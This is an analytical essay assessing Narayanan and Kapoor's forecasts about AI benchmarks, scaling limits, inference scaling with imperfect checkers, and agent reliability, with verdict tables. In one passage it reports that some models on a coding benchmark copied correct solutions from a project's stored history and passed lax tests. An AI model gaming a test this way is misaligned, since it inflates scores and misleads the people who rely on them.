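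Chen and colleagues had asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and all 500 were. A program that gave the same answer every time would therefore get full marks if that answer was "prime" and none if it was "not prime", even though it could not tell the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 numbers that were not prime, each the product of two primes, and left out any with a factor below 30 so that the models could not take shortcuts. GPT-4 had nearly always guessed "prime" in March and nearly always guessed "not prime" in June, while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. None of the four versions could do the task. The models often listed the divisors they needed to check, then gave an answer without checking them.

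The decline in coding was also largely an artefact of the test. The researchers checked only whether the model's output ran unedited, not whether the code was correct. The June version of GPT-4 had started adding text around its code, which counted as a failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the paper contained no evidence of lost capability. Their distinction between capability and behaviour could become an excuse, since a company could always insist that a missing ability is still there, but they ran a test that could have proved them wrong. They also accepted that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explained in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that people build an application around a model's behaviour, and when that behaviour changes without notice, the application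 starts to malfunction.

### The same model with a different prompt

That October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) gave a talk on large language models (LLMs) called *Evaluating LLMs is a minefield*. They added prompt sensitivity to the problems of contamination and construct validity. A score may depend on how the researcher worded the question as well as on the model. One of their examples was a paper that had found a liberal bias in ChatGPT. The paper used multiple-choice questions and a trick that forced the chatbot to give an opinion, so the result did not show how ChatGPT would respond to somebody who simply asked about politics.

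GPT-4's score on the bar exam varied with the prompt. Martínez gave it the multiple-choice questions with only the words "Please answer the following question", and it got 70.9 percent right. With careful instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5 percent. Among candidates who passed, the lower score is at the 48th percentile and the higher at the 82nd. An article could therefore have called GPT-4 an average lawyer or an excellent one, depending on which prompt was used.

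Agents have the same problem, and their scores also depend on the surrounding software. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI upgraded the tools, computing environment and length limits it used for a popular coding test, and the models' scores improved significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. A poor setup makes a model look worse than it is, so prompt sensitivity is a reason to distrust low scores as well as high ones.

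### OpenAI gives up on two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified, the test Epoch AI was running, was the standard measure of programming ability in 2024 and 2025. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed. After the model changes the code, software runs tests the model has not seen, most of which the project's developers wrote to check their own fix.

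In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this test and urged other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers had audited 138 problems that one of its models could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16 percent of the whole benchmark. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the bug report did not mention, so a programmer who fixed the bug but gave the function another name would fail.

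Those flaws make scores too low, but OpenAI also found contamination, which makes them too high. It tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task for some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning correctly mentioned that a setting the tests required was added in a later version of the software. Those 31 problems make up about six percentage points of the score, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI concluded that further gains mostly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Three years earlier, with far less access to the evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor had said much the same about exams.

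OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. If that estimate is right, the best model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Some models had also copied the correct solution from the project's stored history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with another test in its coding index, OpenAI's coding agent rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook a version of Anthropic's agent that had been ahead.

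In The Markup's 2024 article *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests*, Narayanan said that many benchmarks are low quality, but that a popular one is hard to abandon because people want to compare each new model with previous ones.

### Scores on harder and newer questions

If models did well mainly by memorising, they should do badly on questions that are hard to look up, and worse on questions nobody had asked before. They did badly on these questions at first, but soon improved.

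Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that nearly 1,000 experts wrote for a share of $500,000 in prizes. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. The organisers wanted original questions that nobody could answer with a quick search (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). They first tried every question on leading models and rejected any that the models got right. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed, and human reviewers chose among those. The organisers later removed questions that were easy to answer with a web search.

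In early 2025 OpenAI's o1 answered 8.0 percent of the questions correctly, the best result on the full set. A newer model, o3-mini, got 13.4 percent on the questions without images. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The rise from 8 to 74 percent overstates the improvement, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and o1 could not. Tools raised the score of an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, from 56.8 to 64.7 percent, according to a summary of Anthropic's tests also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The organisers' own leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, offers a fairer comparison, and its top score in autumn 2026 was 54.8 percent. The starting score was also low partly because the organisers had thrown out the questions that models could answer.

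Even a rise from 8 to 55 percent in under two years is steep. But the organisers published the questions in 2025, so newer models may have trained on them, which makes the rise weaker evidence against memorising. The organisers kept a private set of questions to detect this, but Scale Labs does not report scores on it.

New competition problems are more convincing evidence, because they don't exist until shortly before the contest. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, scored 51 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and ranked only third of the seven models listed, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Most of the models that researchers tested soon after the 2025 USA olympiad had scored below 5 percent on it. All these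 problems require written proofs, so guessing a number earns no credit. Models have probably learned standard techniques from older contests, but so have the human contestants. AI has since found proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades and that no training data contained.

### From exams to paid work

Models can have real ability and still disappoint at work. The trial of medical advice at Oxford found a wide gap between what models knew and what their users learned from them. Another gap appears when companies test models on jobs instead of questions. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that freelancers had completed for pay, and its score is the share that an agent finishes to an acceptable standard. Anthropic published results for four models on both this test and Humanity's Last Exam:

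| Model | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 20.8% |

GPT-6 Astra was ten points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the exam, but about equal to it on the freelance projects. Fable 5.2 scored only nine points higher than Fable 5.1 on the exam, but finished more than twice as many projects. The model with the best exam score also did best on the projects, so the exam was of some use, but its scores were not enough to predict the project results. Four models on one company's page are weak evidence, though the pattern is what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

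Tests of work can mislead too. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results on GDPval-AA, in which AI judges compare pieces of professional work. The test uses a rating system borrowed from chess, with human performance set at 1,000 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 1,818, which on the usual formula means the judges would prefer its work to a person's about 99 times in 100. Yet its successor, Fable 5.1, could complete fewer than a fifth of the freelance projects. The two tests use different tasks and standards, so both results may be correct, but a reader who saw only one would badly misjudge what these models can do in an office. A single score on an agent test also leaves out how much the agent costs to run and how reliable it is.

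In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor recommended studying professionals who use AI in their jobs, because lawyers have the internet and colleagues and do not work under exam conditions. Companies have only partly followed this advice. The current index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code, but the index still evaluates models working without a professional.

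### Three claims and their verdicts

| Claim | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Reported scores were inflated. | Held |
| Exam scores do not predict effects on professions. | Held |
| High scores reflected memorising more than ability. | Partly held, and only because of the hedges |

The claim that benchmark scores were inflated was correct, but the most famous example, GPT-4's bar exam score, was inflated for a reason Narayanan and Kapoor had not suggested. They suspected contamination, meaning that the model had been trained on the test questions, and nobody has shown that this raised the bar score. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified later confirmed their general suspicion that contamination inflates benchmark scores.

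Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that ChatGPT replacing professionals "remains far-fetched", and noted that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 jobs in the 1950 American census, elevator operator. Law firms did not replace their lawyers with GPT-4, and by 2024 Narayanan thought generative AI had helped in the legal field without revolutionising it. But he and Kapoor overstated the case in their October 2023 talk, when they said that we learn "almost nothing" about language models from human exams. GPT-4 did far better on the bar exam than GPT-3.5, which had scored in the bottom tenth, and was also much more useful. Exam results can therefore show that one generation of models is better than the last, even if they don't show how those models will affect lawyers.

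Narayanan and Kapoor were definite that GPT-4 had memorised some Codeforces problems, and for easy contest problems in 2023 memory does seem to have mattered more than ability. About the legal and medical exams, they said only "we can't be sure." They also argued more generally that a model that has seen many similar questions can get by with shallower reasoning than a person needs, so a high score is not evidence of deep reasoning. This was reasonable to say about GPT-4, but some contrary evidence appeared almost at once. They had cited a business-school question that ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, got wrong after someone changed a few details. A reader tried the altered question on GPT-4 and reported that it answered correctly every time.

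## Did progress from scaling run out, as they expected?

Progress did not run out, although one source of it became less productive. For several years AI companies had improved language models mainly through model scaling, making them larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Narayanan told Semafor in September 2023 that this had "already basically stopped yielding dividends", and in May 2024 he still had a hunch that it had basically run out. Larger models did later start to bring smaller gains for the money. But in late 2024 companies began selling models trained to reason at length before answering, and in November 2026 a mathematician working with one of their successors proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

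### What a scaling law measures

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's size, data and computing power to its error in predicting the next word. Researchers often express this error as perplexity. Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to the next two words of a text. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. The model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Perplexity falls steadily as developers scale up.

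In *AI scaling myths*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this but denied that it lets anyone forecast what a larger model will be able to do. They called perplexity "more or less irrelevant to end users", who want to know whether a model can summarise a contract or fix a bug. Larger models had gained such abilities so far, but no law predicts which ability will come next or guarantees that any will.

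A steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability to anyone who checks only final answers. A model that gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 90 percent of the time will get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it will get all ten right about 90 percent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote that researchers could predict new abilities if they found a measure that changes smoothly, but they thought such measures were hard to find for tasks that combine several skills.

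Their logic is sound, but perplexity may be a better guide to what a model can do than they acknowledged. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed using perplexity to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. The proposal would make little sense if perplexity were unrelated to a model's capabilities.

### The case against ever larger models

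Narayanan and Kapoor had several reasons to expect progress from scaling to run out, and the most familiar was a shortage of data. Companies were already using all the text they could easily get. People often suggested transcribing YouTube, which has about 150 billion minutes of video. Continuous speech at 150 words a minute would yield over 22 trillion words, but most of the video is music, still images, game footage and the like. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that the transcripts would contain far fewer than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used to train its Llama 3 models, even before removing duplicates and junk.

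Some developers hoped to make up the shortfall with synthetic data, which is text that models generate. Narayanan and Kapoor did not think developers "are using (or can use)" it to increase the volume of training data. They thought it was good for filling specific gaps, such as in mathematics or in languages with little written text. They discussed one spectacular success, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself. It used slow calculation to find good moves, trained a fast network to imitate them, and then used the improved network with more calculation to find even better moves. They thought the same method might work for writing code, but expected domains where it works "to be the exception rather than the rule".

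Narayanan and Kapoor also thought customers wanted cheaper models more than bigger ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was about as good or better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus and was more capable. They therefore doubted that building bigger models made business sense. They still expected the computing power used for training to keep growing, because a small model has to train for longer to match a large one.

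Their deepest argument was about whether language models can do much beyond the tasks represented in their training data. If models can't, more data stops helping once it covers every task people write about. Narayanan and Kapoor called the evidence incomplete but wrote that they "lean toward the skeptical view", partly because models did poorly on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks. They concluded there was "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

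They were more careful about when scaling would end. The industry, they said, might have "a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left", meaning perhaps a hundredfold increase, or scaling might already be over. They compared language models to passenger jets, which got faster for decades until airlines decided that fuel mattered more than speed, a change nobody could have predicted from a graph of past speeds.

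### A change of tone in December 2024

In late 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models, and many people in the industry decided that model scaling was dead. Narayanan, Kapoor and their Princeton colleague Benedikt Ströbl argued in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that this conclusion was premature. They thought that "scaling as usual" had ended with models of GPT-4's class, since these had used up most of the readily available data. But further progress might only need new ideas, such as training on YouTube videos instead of their transcripts, and no one had shown that those ideas had failed. The reported problems could also have had mundane causes, such as technical faults in very large training runs.

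Their main subject was inference scaling, which means using more computing power when a model is run. OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Narayanan and colleagues expected inference scaling to bring rapid gains in the short term, but mostly on problems with clear correct answers, such as coding and mathematics. On these problems, writing out the steps helps a language model much as pen and paper help a person, and software can often check the result.

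For writing or translation, they found it "hard to see how inference scaling can make a big difference". A model whose training data lacks the idioms of a little-written language cannot work them out by reasoning for longer. Early exam results fitted this view, with o1 doing far better than GPT-4o in mathematics and physics, slightly better in biology, and hardly better in English.

They were also doubtful about how far the method would go, and wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether any real-world problem would benefit from a model generating millions of tokens.

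In their own test of how well agents could reproduce the results of research papers, the best agent scored 38 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 24 percent with the reasoning model o1-mini. They blamed two fixable problems: the agent software suited ordinary models, and developers had not yet trained reasoning models by letting them use tools and learn from the results. They wrote that fixing these problems might let agents build complex, working apps from a prompt. OpenAI trained its next major reasoning model, o3, to use tools in this way, and agents that build whole applications soon followed.

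### Why a faulty checker sets a ceiling

The same three researchers had studied the simplest kind of inference scaling, in which a model generates answers to a problem until one passes an automatic check. Their paper, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), was originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*. Its central result follows from simple algebra.

Suppose each try is right with probability *p*. Right answers always pass the check, and wrong answers pass at a rate *f*. A try then passes and is right with probability *p*, and passes and is wrong with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. So the chance that an accepted answer is right is

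*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If *p* is 0.1 and *f* is 0.05, about 100 of every 1,000 tries are right, and all of those pass. Of the 900 wrong ones, 45 also pass, so 69 percent of the 145 accepted answers are right. The number of tries does not appear in the formula, so making more of them raises the chance that something will pass without making a passing answer more likely to be right.

With a perfect checker, *f* is zero and every accepted answer is right, however weak the model. The difference is greatest on hard problems:

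| Chance that one try is right | Accepted answers that are right, if 5% of wrong ones pass | Same, with a perfect checker | Average tries needed with a perfect checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | 100% | 2 |
| 10% | 69% | 100% | 10 |
| 1% | 17% | 100% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 100% | 1,000 |

When a problem is very hard, almost all the answers a faulty checker accepts are wrong, whereas with a perfect checker the problem only takes longer to solve. Mathematicians have a nearly perfect checker, because they can write a proof in a programming language such as Lean precisely enough for software to verify every step. Stroebl and colleagues gave proof checkers as their example of a checker that never accepts a wrong answer.

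Programmers mostly have to rely on unit tests, which run code on a few examples. One model in the study had to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. Its version also dropped everything after the decimal point, but passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues checked programs written by AI models with a coding benchmark's standard tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find out which of the accepted programs worked. More of the weaker models' incorrect programs passed the standard tests. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited tries.

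In practice, accuracy can also fall with more tries, because a task that takes many tries is probably hard. The researchers built a simple model of this with figures from a small Llama model. On each try, Llama had an 87 percent chance of solving an easy task and a 13 percent chance of solving a hard one. Easy tasks made up 58 percent of the total, and a quarter of wrong programs were accepted. In this model, a program accepted on the first try is right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent on the second try and 42 percent on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two tries.

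This argument is correct but narrower than it might seem. Computing power can also be used to improve checking. Suppose the example above included a second test that lets through 5 percent of wrong answers and makes its mistakes independently of the first. The share of accepted answers that are right would then rise from 69 to 98 percent. Training can also raise *p*, which is fixed in the formula. Stroebl and colleagues explicitly left out the kind of training that produced o1, but they suggested that a weak model with a faulty checker would produce poor training material for reasoning models, so further gains would need stronger models or better checkers.

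### What happened to larger models

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model yet. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 got about 62 percent right, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4o. So a larger model still brought a benefit, at least in factual recall. But developers paid 30 times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and OpenAI stopped offering them the larger model that July.

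GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5, though it expected later models to use more. GPT-5 disappointed many people who had hoped for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but measurements suggest steady progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's results as 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. OpenAI had released o3 less than four months before GPT-5, so at that pace the figure would double in six or seven months. The task length at which GPT-5 succeeded 80 percent of the time was 25 minutes, only five minutes longer than o3's.

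Companies seldom reveal the size of their best models, so the evidence comes mostly from models that anyone can download, and these have grown. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training, and Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, had a trillion. But Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, which keeps it cheap to run. The critics were right that cost would shape model design, but wrong if they meant that models would stop getting bigger.

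They were also wrong to expect that synthetic data would fill gaps in training data but not add much to its volume. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as were used for Llama 3. Its developers said they had used earlier Qwen models to generate trillions of those tokens.

Narayanan's flat claim of "no dividends" in 2023 was therefore wrong. GPT-4.5 knew more than its smaller predecessor, and in November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, credited much of the improvement in Gemini 3 to better pre-training, the first and broadest phase of training. Vinyals works for Google and had reason to say this, but even smaller dividends than before are enough to refute the claim. The 2024 version, offered only as a hunch, was right that size alone would no longer drive progress.

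### The mathematics of 2026

In December 2024, days after the essay on slowing progress, OpenAI announced o3. It had a version of the model tested on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few coloured grids. Tests of this kind had made Narayanan and Kapoor sceptical. GPT-4o had scored 5 percent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that o3 scored 75.7 percent using about 330,000 tokens per puzzle, and 87.5 percent using about 57 million. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, and the last 12 points took over 170 times as much text, but using tens of millions of tokens did raise the score.

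Puzzles are not a "real-world problem", which is what the critics had asked for. Research mathematics is a better test, and progress there was extraordinary. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes these six months:

- **May:** An OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
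- **September:** OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion. It is one of seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize.
- **October:** OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Williams counts 706, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives 377.
- **November:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

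The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that the zeta function equals zero only at points on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function's behaviour is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), AI had already proved a weaker statement, that the zeros lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of a certain region, and human experts had worked through that proof by October.

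Nobody has yet done the same for Alpöge's proof, which consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians are still sure that the proof is correct, because they could check it without reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers did this within a day. They used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement that looked like it. Then they ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have been proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as the usual foundations of mathematics are sound.

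This is nearly the case *f* = 0. A reliable checker matters even more for a long proof than for a short answer, because mistakes accumulate. If a proof had 1,000 steps and each were 99.9 percent likely to be right, the whole proof would be right only 37 percent of the time. A reliable checker catches each mistake before later steps build on it. So the critics' own reasoning explains why AI got so far in mathematics, though they did not predict how far it would get. Their question about millions of tokens has also been answered, since 17 million lines of code contain at least 17 million tokens.

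Alpöge's expertise also mattered. He guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to Quanta.

AI has produced new algorithms too. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs, software tests them, and the best ones become the starting point for further attempts. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, even when the numbers are complex. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Algebra can confirm that such a method is correct, so the system could make many attempts without accepting a wrong one.

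Narayanan and Kapoor could still defend the view that models do little beyond their training data, but that limit matters little if models can prove the Riemann hypothesis within it. Models do train on a great many proofs, so proving a theorem is a familiar task even when the theorem is new. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, so Claude may have combined known methods on a vast scale. But human mathematicians also build on known methods.

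### Writing, translation and judgement

Progress has been slower on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. On November 20, 2026, the day Alpöge announced his proof, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's time measure had been doubling about every four months and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised.

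The likely reason is that most of the recent gains in mathematics and code came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model's successful attempts. A computer can check a proof within seconds, but finding out whether somebody chose a good research question may take years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, shares the critics' distinction between tasks that can be tested and tasks that can't, though he disagrees with them about nearly everything else. He regards the Riemann proof as an alarming sign and expects its methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", in a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He and the critics disagree about how many tasks are testable. Yudkowsky thinks improving AI itself is one of them, while Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing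 chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

Checkability does not explain everything, however. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes uneven progress in the company's own technical work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 79 percent of checks on training runs and 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs the company's models. Code is supposed to be easy to check, and a programmer can test whether such software runs, but testing whether it is fast, safe and easy for colleagues to maintain may be much harder.

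There is too little evidence to judge whether progress from scaling ran out in writing and translation. Neither has an agreed score comparable to the number of theorems proved, and translation was already good in 2022, which left less room to improve. One early result suggests that the critics' example was too pessimistic, because a model can look up an idiom that it could not work out by thinking longer. In 2024 Google gave a Gemini model a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material.

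| Call | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| Model scaling had "already basically stopped yielding dividends" (2023). | Failed |
| Narayanan's hunch that scaling had basically run out (May 2024). | Partly held |
| Developers were not using synthetic data to increase the volume of training data, and could not (June 2024). | Failed |
| Bigger models did not look like a wise business move (June 2024). | Partly held |
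| Models probably do little beyond the tasks in their training data (June 2024). | Partly held, and only because of the hedge |
| Scaling alone has virtually no chance of leading to AGI (June 2024). | Open |
| Declaring model scaling dead was premature (December 2024). | Held |
| Inference scaling would bring fast but uneven gains, mainly where answers can be checked (December 2024). | Held |
| It would probably make little difference to writing or translation (December 2024). | Open |
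| It remained to be seen whether millions of tokens would help with a real problem (December 2024). | Partly held, and only because of the hedge |

The prediction about AGI may never be settled. Every leading company now combines scaling with reasoning and tools, so no one is likely to find out what scaling alone would have achieved.

### Were they right to stop deferring to insiders?

The December 2024 essay also urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to AI companies' predictions. Narayanan and colleagues argued that insiders know little that outsiders don't. Several companies were close to the state of the art, and some published their models, so any one company's secrets gave it a lead of a few months at most, which hardly matters for a forecast about the next three years. They also thought that technical skill doesn't help much when forecasting means extending a line on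 a graph, and pointed out that insiders have money at stake.

Their main example was Ilya Sutskever. At OpenAI, which needed to raise money for ever larger models, he was probably the best-known advocate of scaling. By late 2024 he had his own, much smaller company and was saying the age of scaling was over. His shift is consistent with the charge of self-interest, but equally consistent with an honest change of mind, since many researchers without a company to promote had come to the same view.

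Insiders' forecasts have a mixed record. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than the smartest human within about two years. That did not happen. Even in November 2026, the best model on the Remote Labor Index could complete only 41 percent of the freelance projects. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and that date has not yet come. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. He said it would be able to prove unsolved theorems, write difficult software from scratch and write extremely good novels. AI can now do the first and much of the second. In November 2024, when newspapers were reporting that progress had stalled, Sam Altman of OpenAI correctly wrote "there is no wall".

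The insiders were therefore too optimistic about dates, at least in their bolder predictions, but they were closer than the critics on how much progress was coming. A weakness in the argument about secrets became clear almost immediately, with o3. A lead of a few months matters little if insiders have seen only a slightly better score, but it matters a great deal if they have discovered that a new method works. By December 2024, people at OpenAI had seen what more reasoning could do.

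Trusting independent experts instead would not have helped much. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. According to Williams, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Discounting a chief executive's timeline is sensible because the company is raising money, but in these two years readers who also discounted the claims of rapid progress ended up further from the truth.

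## Were they right to distrust AI agents and their demonstrations?

Narayanan and Kapoor usually had good grounds when they questioned a particular demonstration of an AI agent, and they were right that agents were less dependable than their best performances suggested. But agents improved faster than a reader of these criticisms would have guessed. Some of the clearest evidence is from CORE-Bench, Narayanan and Kapoor's own test of whether agents can reproduce published research, where the best score rose from about 20 percent in September 2024 to 95 percent in December 2025.

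### Elaborate agents and simple retries

In early 2024 researchers were publishing increasingly elaborate agents and ranking them by accuracy alone. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) objected that developers can raise accuracy simply by spending more. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so an agent that makes many attempts will often beat one that makes only one, even if its design is no better. They therefore measured each agent's running cost as well as its accuracy.

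Their main experiment used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with a few example tests, which an agent can run before submitting its program. Separate tests then determine whether the program is correct. The researchers re-ran three published agents. LDB steps through a failing program to find the fault, Reflexion writes a critique of its failed attempt before trying again, and LATS explores many alternative solutions.

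They compared these with much simpler strategies. "Retry" asks the model again, up to five times, if its program fails the example tests. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's choice of words more random on later attempts, so that it is likelier to try something different. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. These are the averages of five runs, with the cost of attempting all 164 problems:

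| Agent | Problems solved | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, asked once | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4 with retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4 with warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. LDB did as well as warming but cost more than twice as much. Many researchers believed that planning, reflection and debugging explained these agents' high scores, but the results of this experiment did not support that belief.

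The result was narrow because HumanEval is easy. GPT-4 alone solved nearly 90 percent of its problems, so elaborate methods could add little. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that these methods might help with harder programming. Similar methods soon did help, once developers trained models such as o1 to plan and check their own work.

The paper's other main criticism was that many agent benchmarks lacked suitable hold-outs, which are tasks that developers do not see while they build an agent. The more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the hidden tasks should differ from the visible ones. New problems of the same kind are enough to test an agent that only solves school arithmetic, but an agent that is supposed to handle anything on the web needs hidden tasks of entirely new kinds. Of the 17 benchmarks the researchers examined, only five had suitable hold-outs or plans for them,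 and seven had no hold-outs at all.

They used WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of popular websites, to show how benchmark rankings can mislead. The leading agent, STeP, completed 35.8 percent of the tasks, more than twice as many as the best agent in the original WebArena paper. Its developers had written rules for the specific tasks in the benchmark. For example, STeP found a user's profile by adding "/user/" and the person's name to the web address, a method that would fail if the site changed its address format. This design was sensible for the developers' goal of automating known tasks, but a company that chose STeP for its rank could not have expected similar results on other websites.

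The same paper gave a reason why scores might be too low. Benchmarks usually test an agent working alone, whereas a real user can point out its mistakes. In one study it cited, simple human feedback raised GPT-4's score on a set of hard programming problems from zero to over 86 percent.

### A hundred steps at 99 percent

In December 2024 Narayanan and colleagues described a "capability-reliability gap", in which an agent may be able to do a task but not reliably enough to do it unsupervised. They asked readers to imagine a food delivery app that works only 80 percent of the time.

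The gap grows with the length of the task because errors accumulate. If the steps are independent and any error ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To succeed nine times in ten, it would have to get each step right 99.9 percent of the time.

Agents can escape this sum because many errors do not ruin the result. If a program crashes, the agent reads the error message and fixes the fault. Suppose the agent still makes an error on one step in 100 but notices and repairs some of them:

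| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps |
| --- | --- |
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
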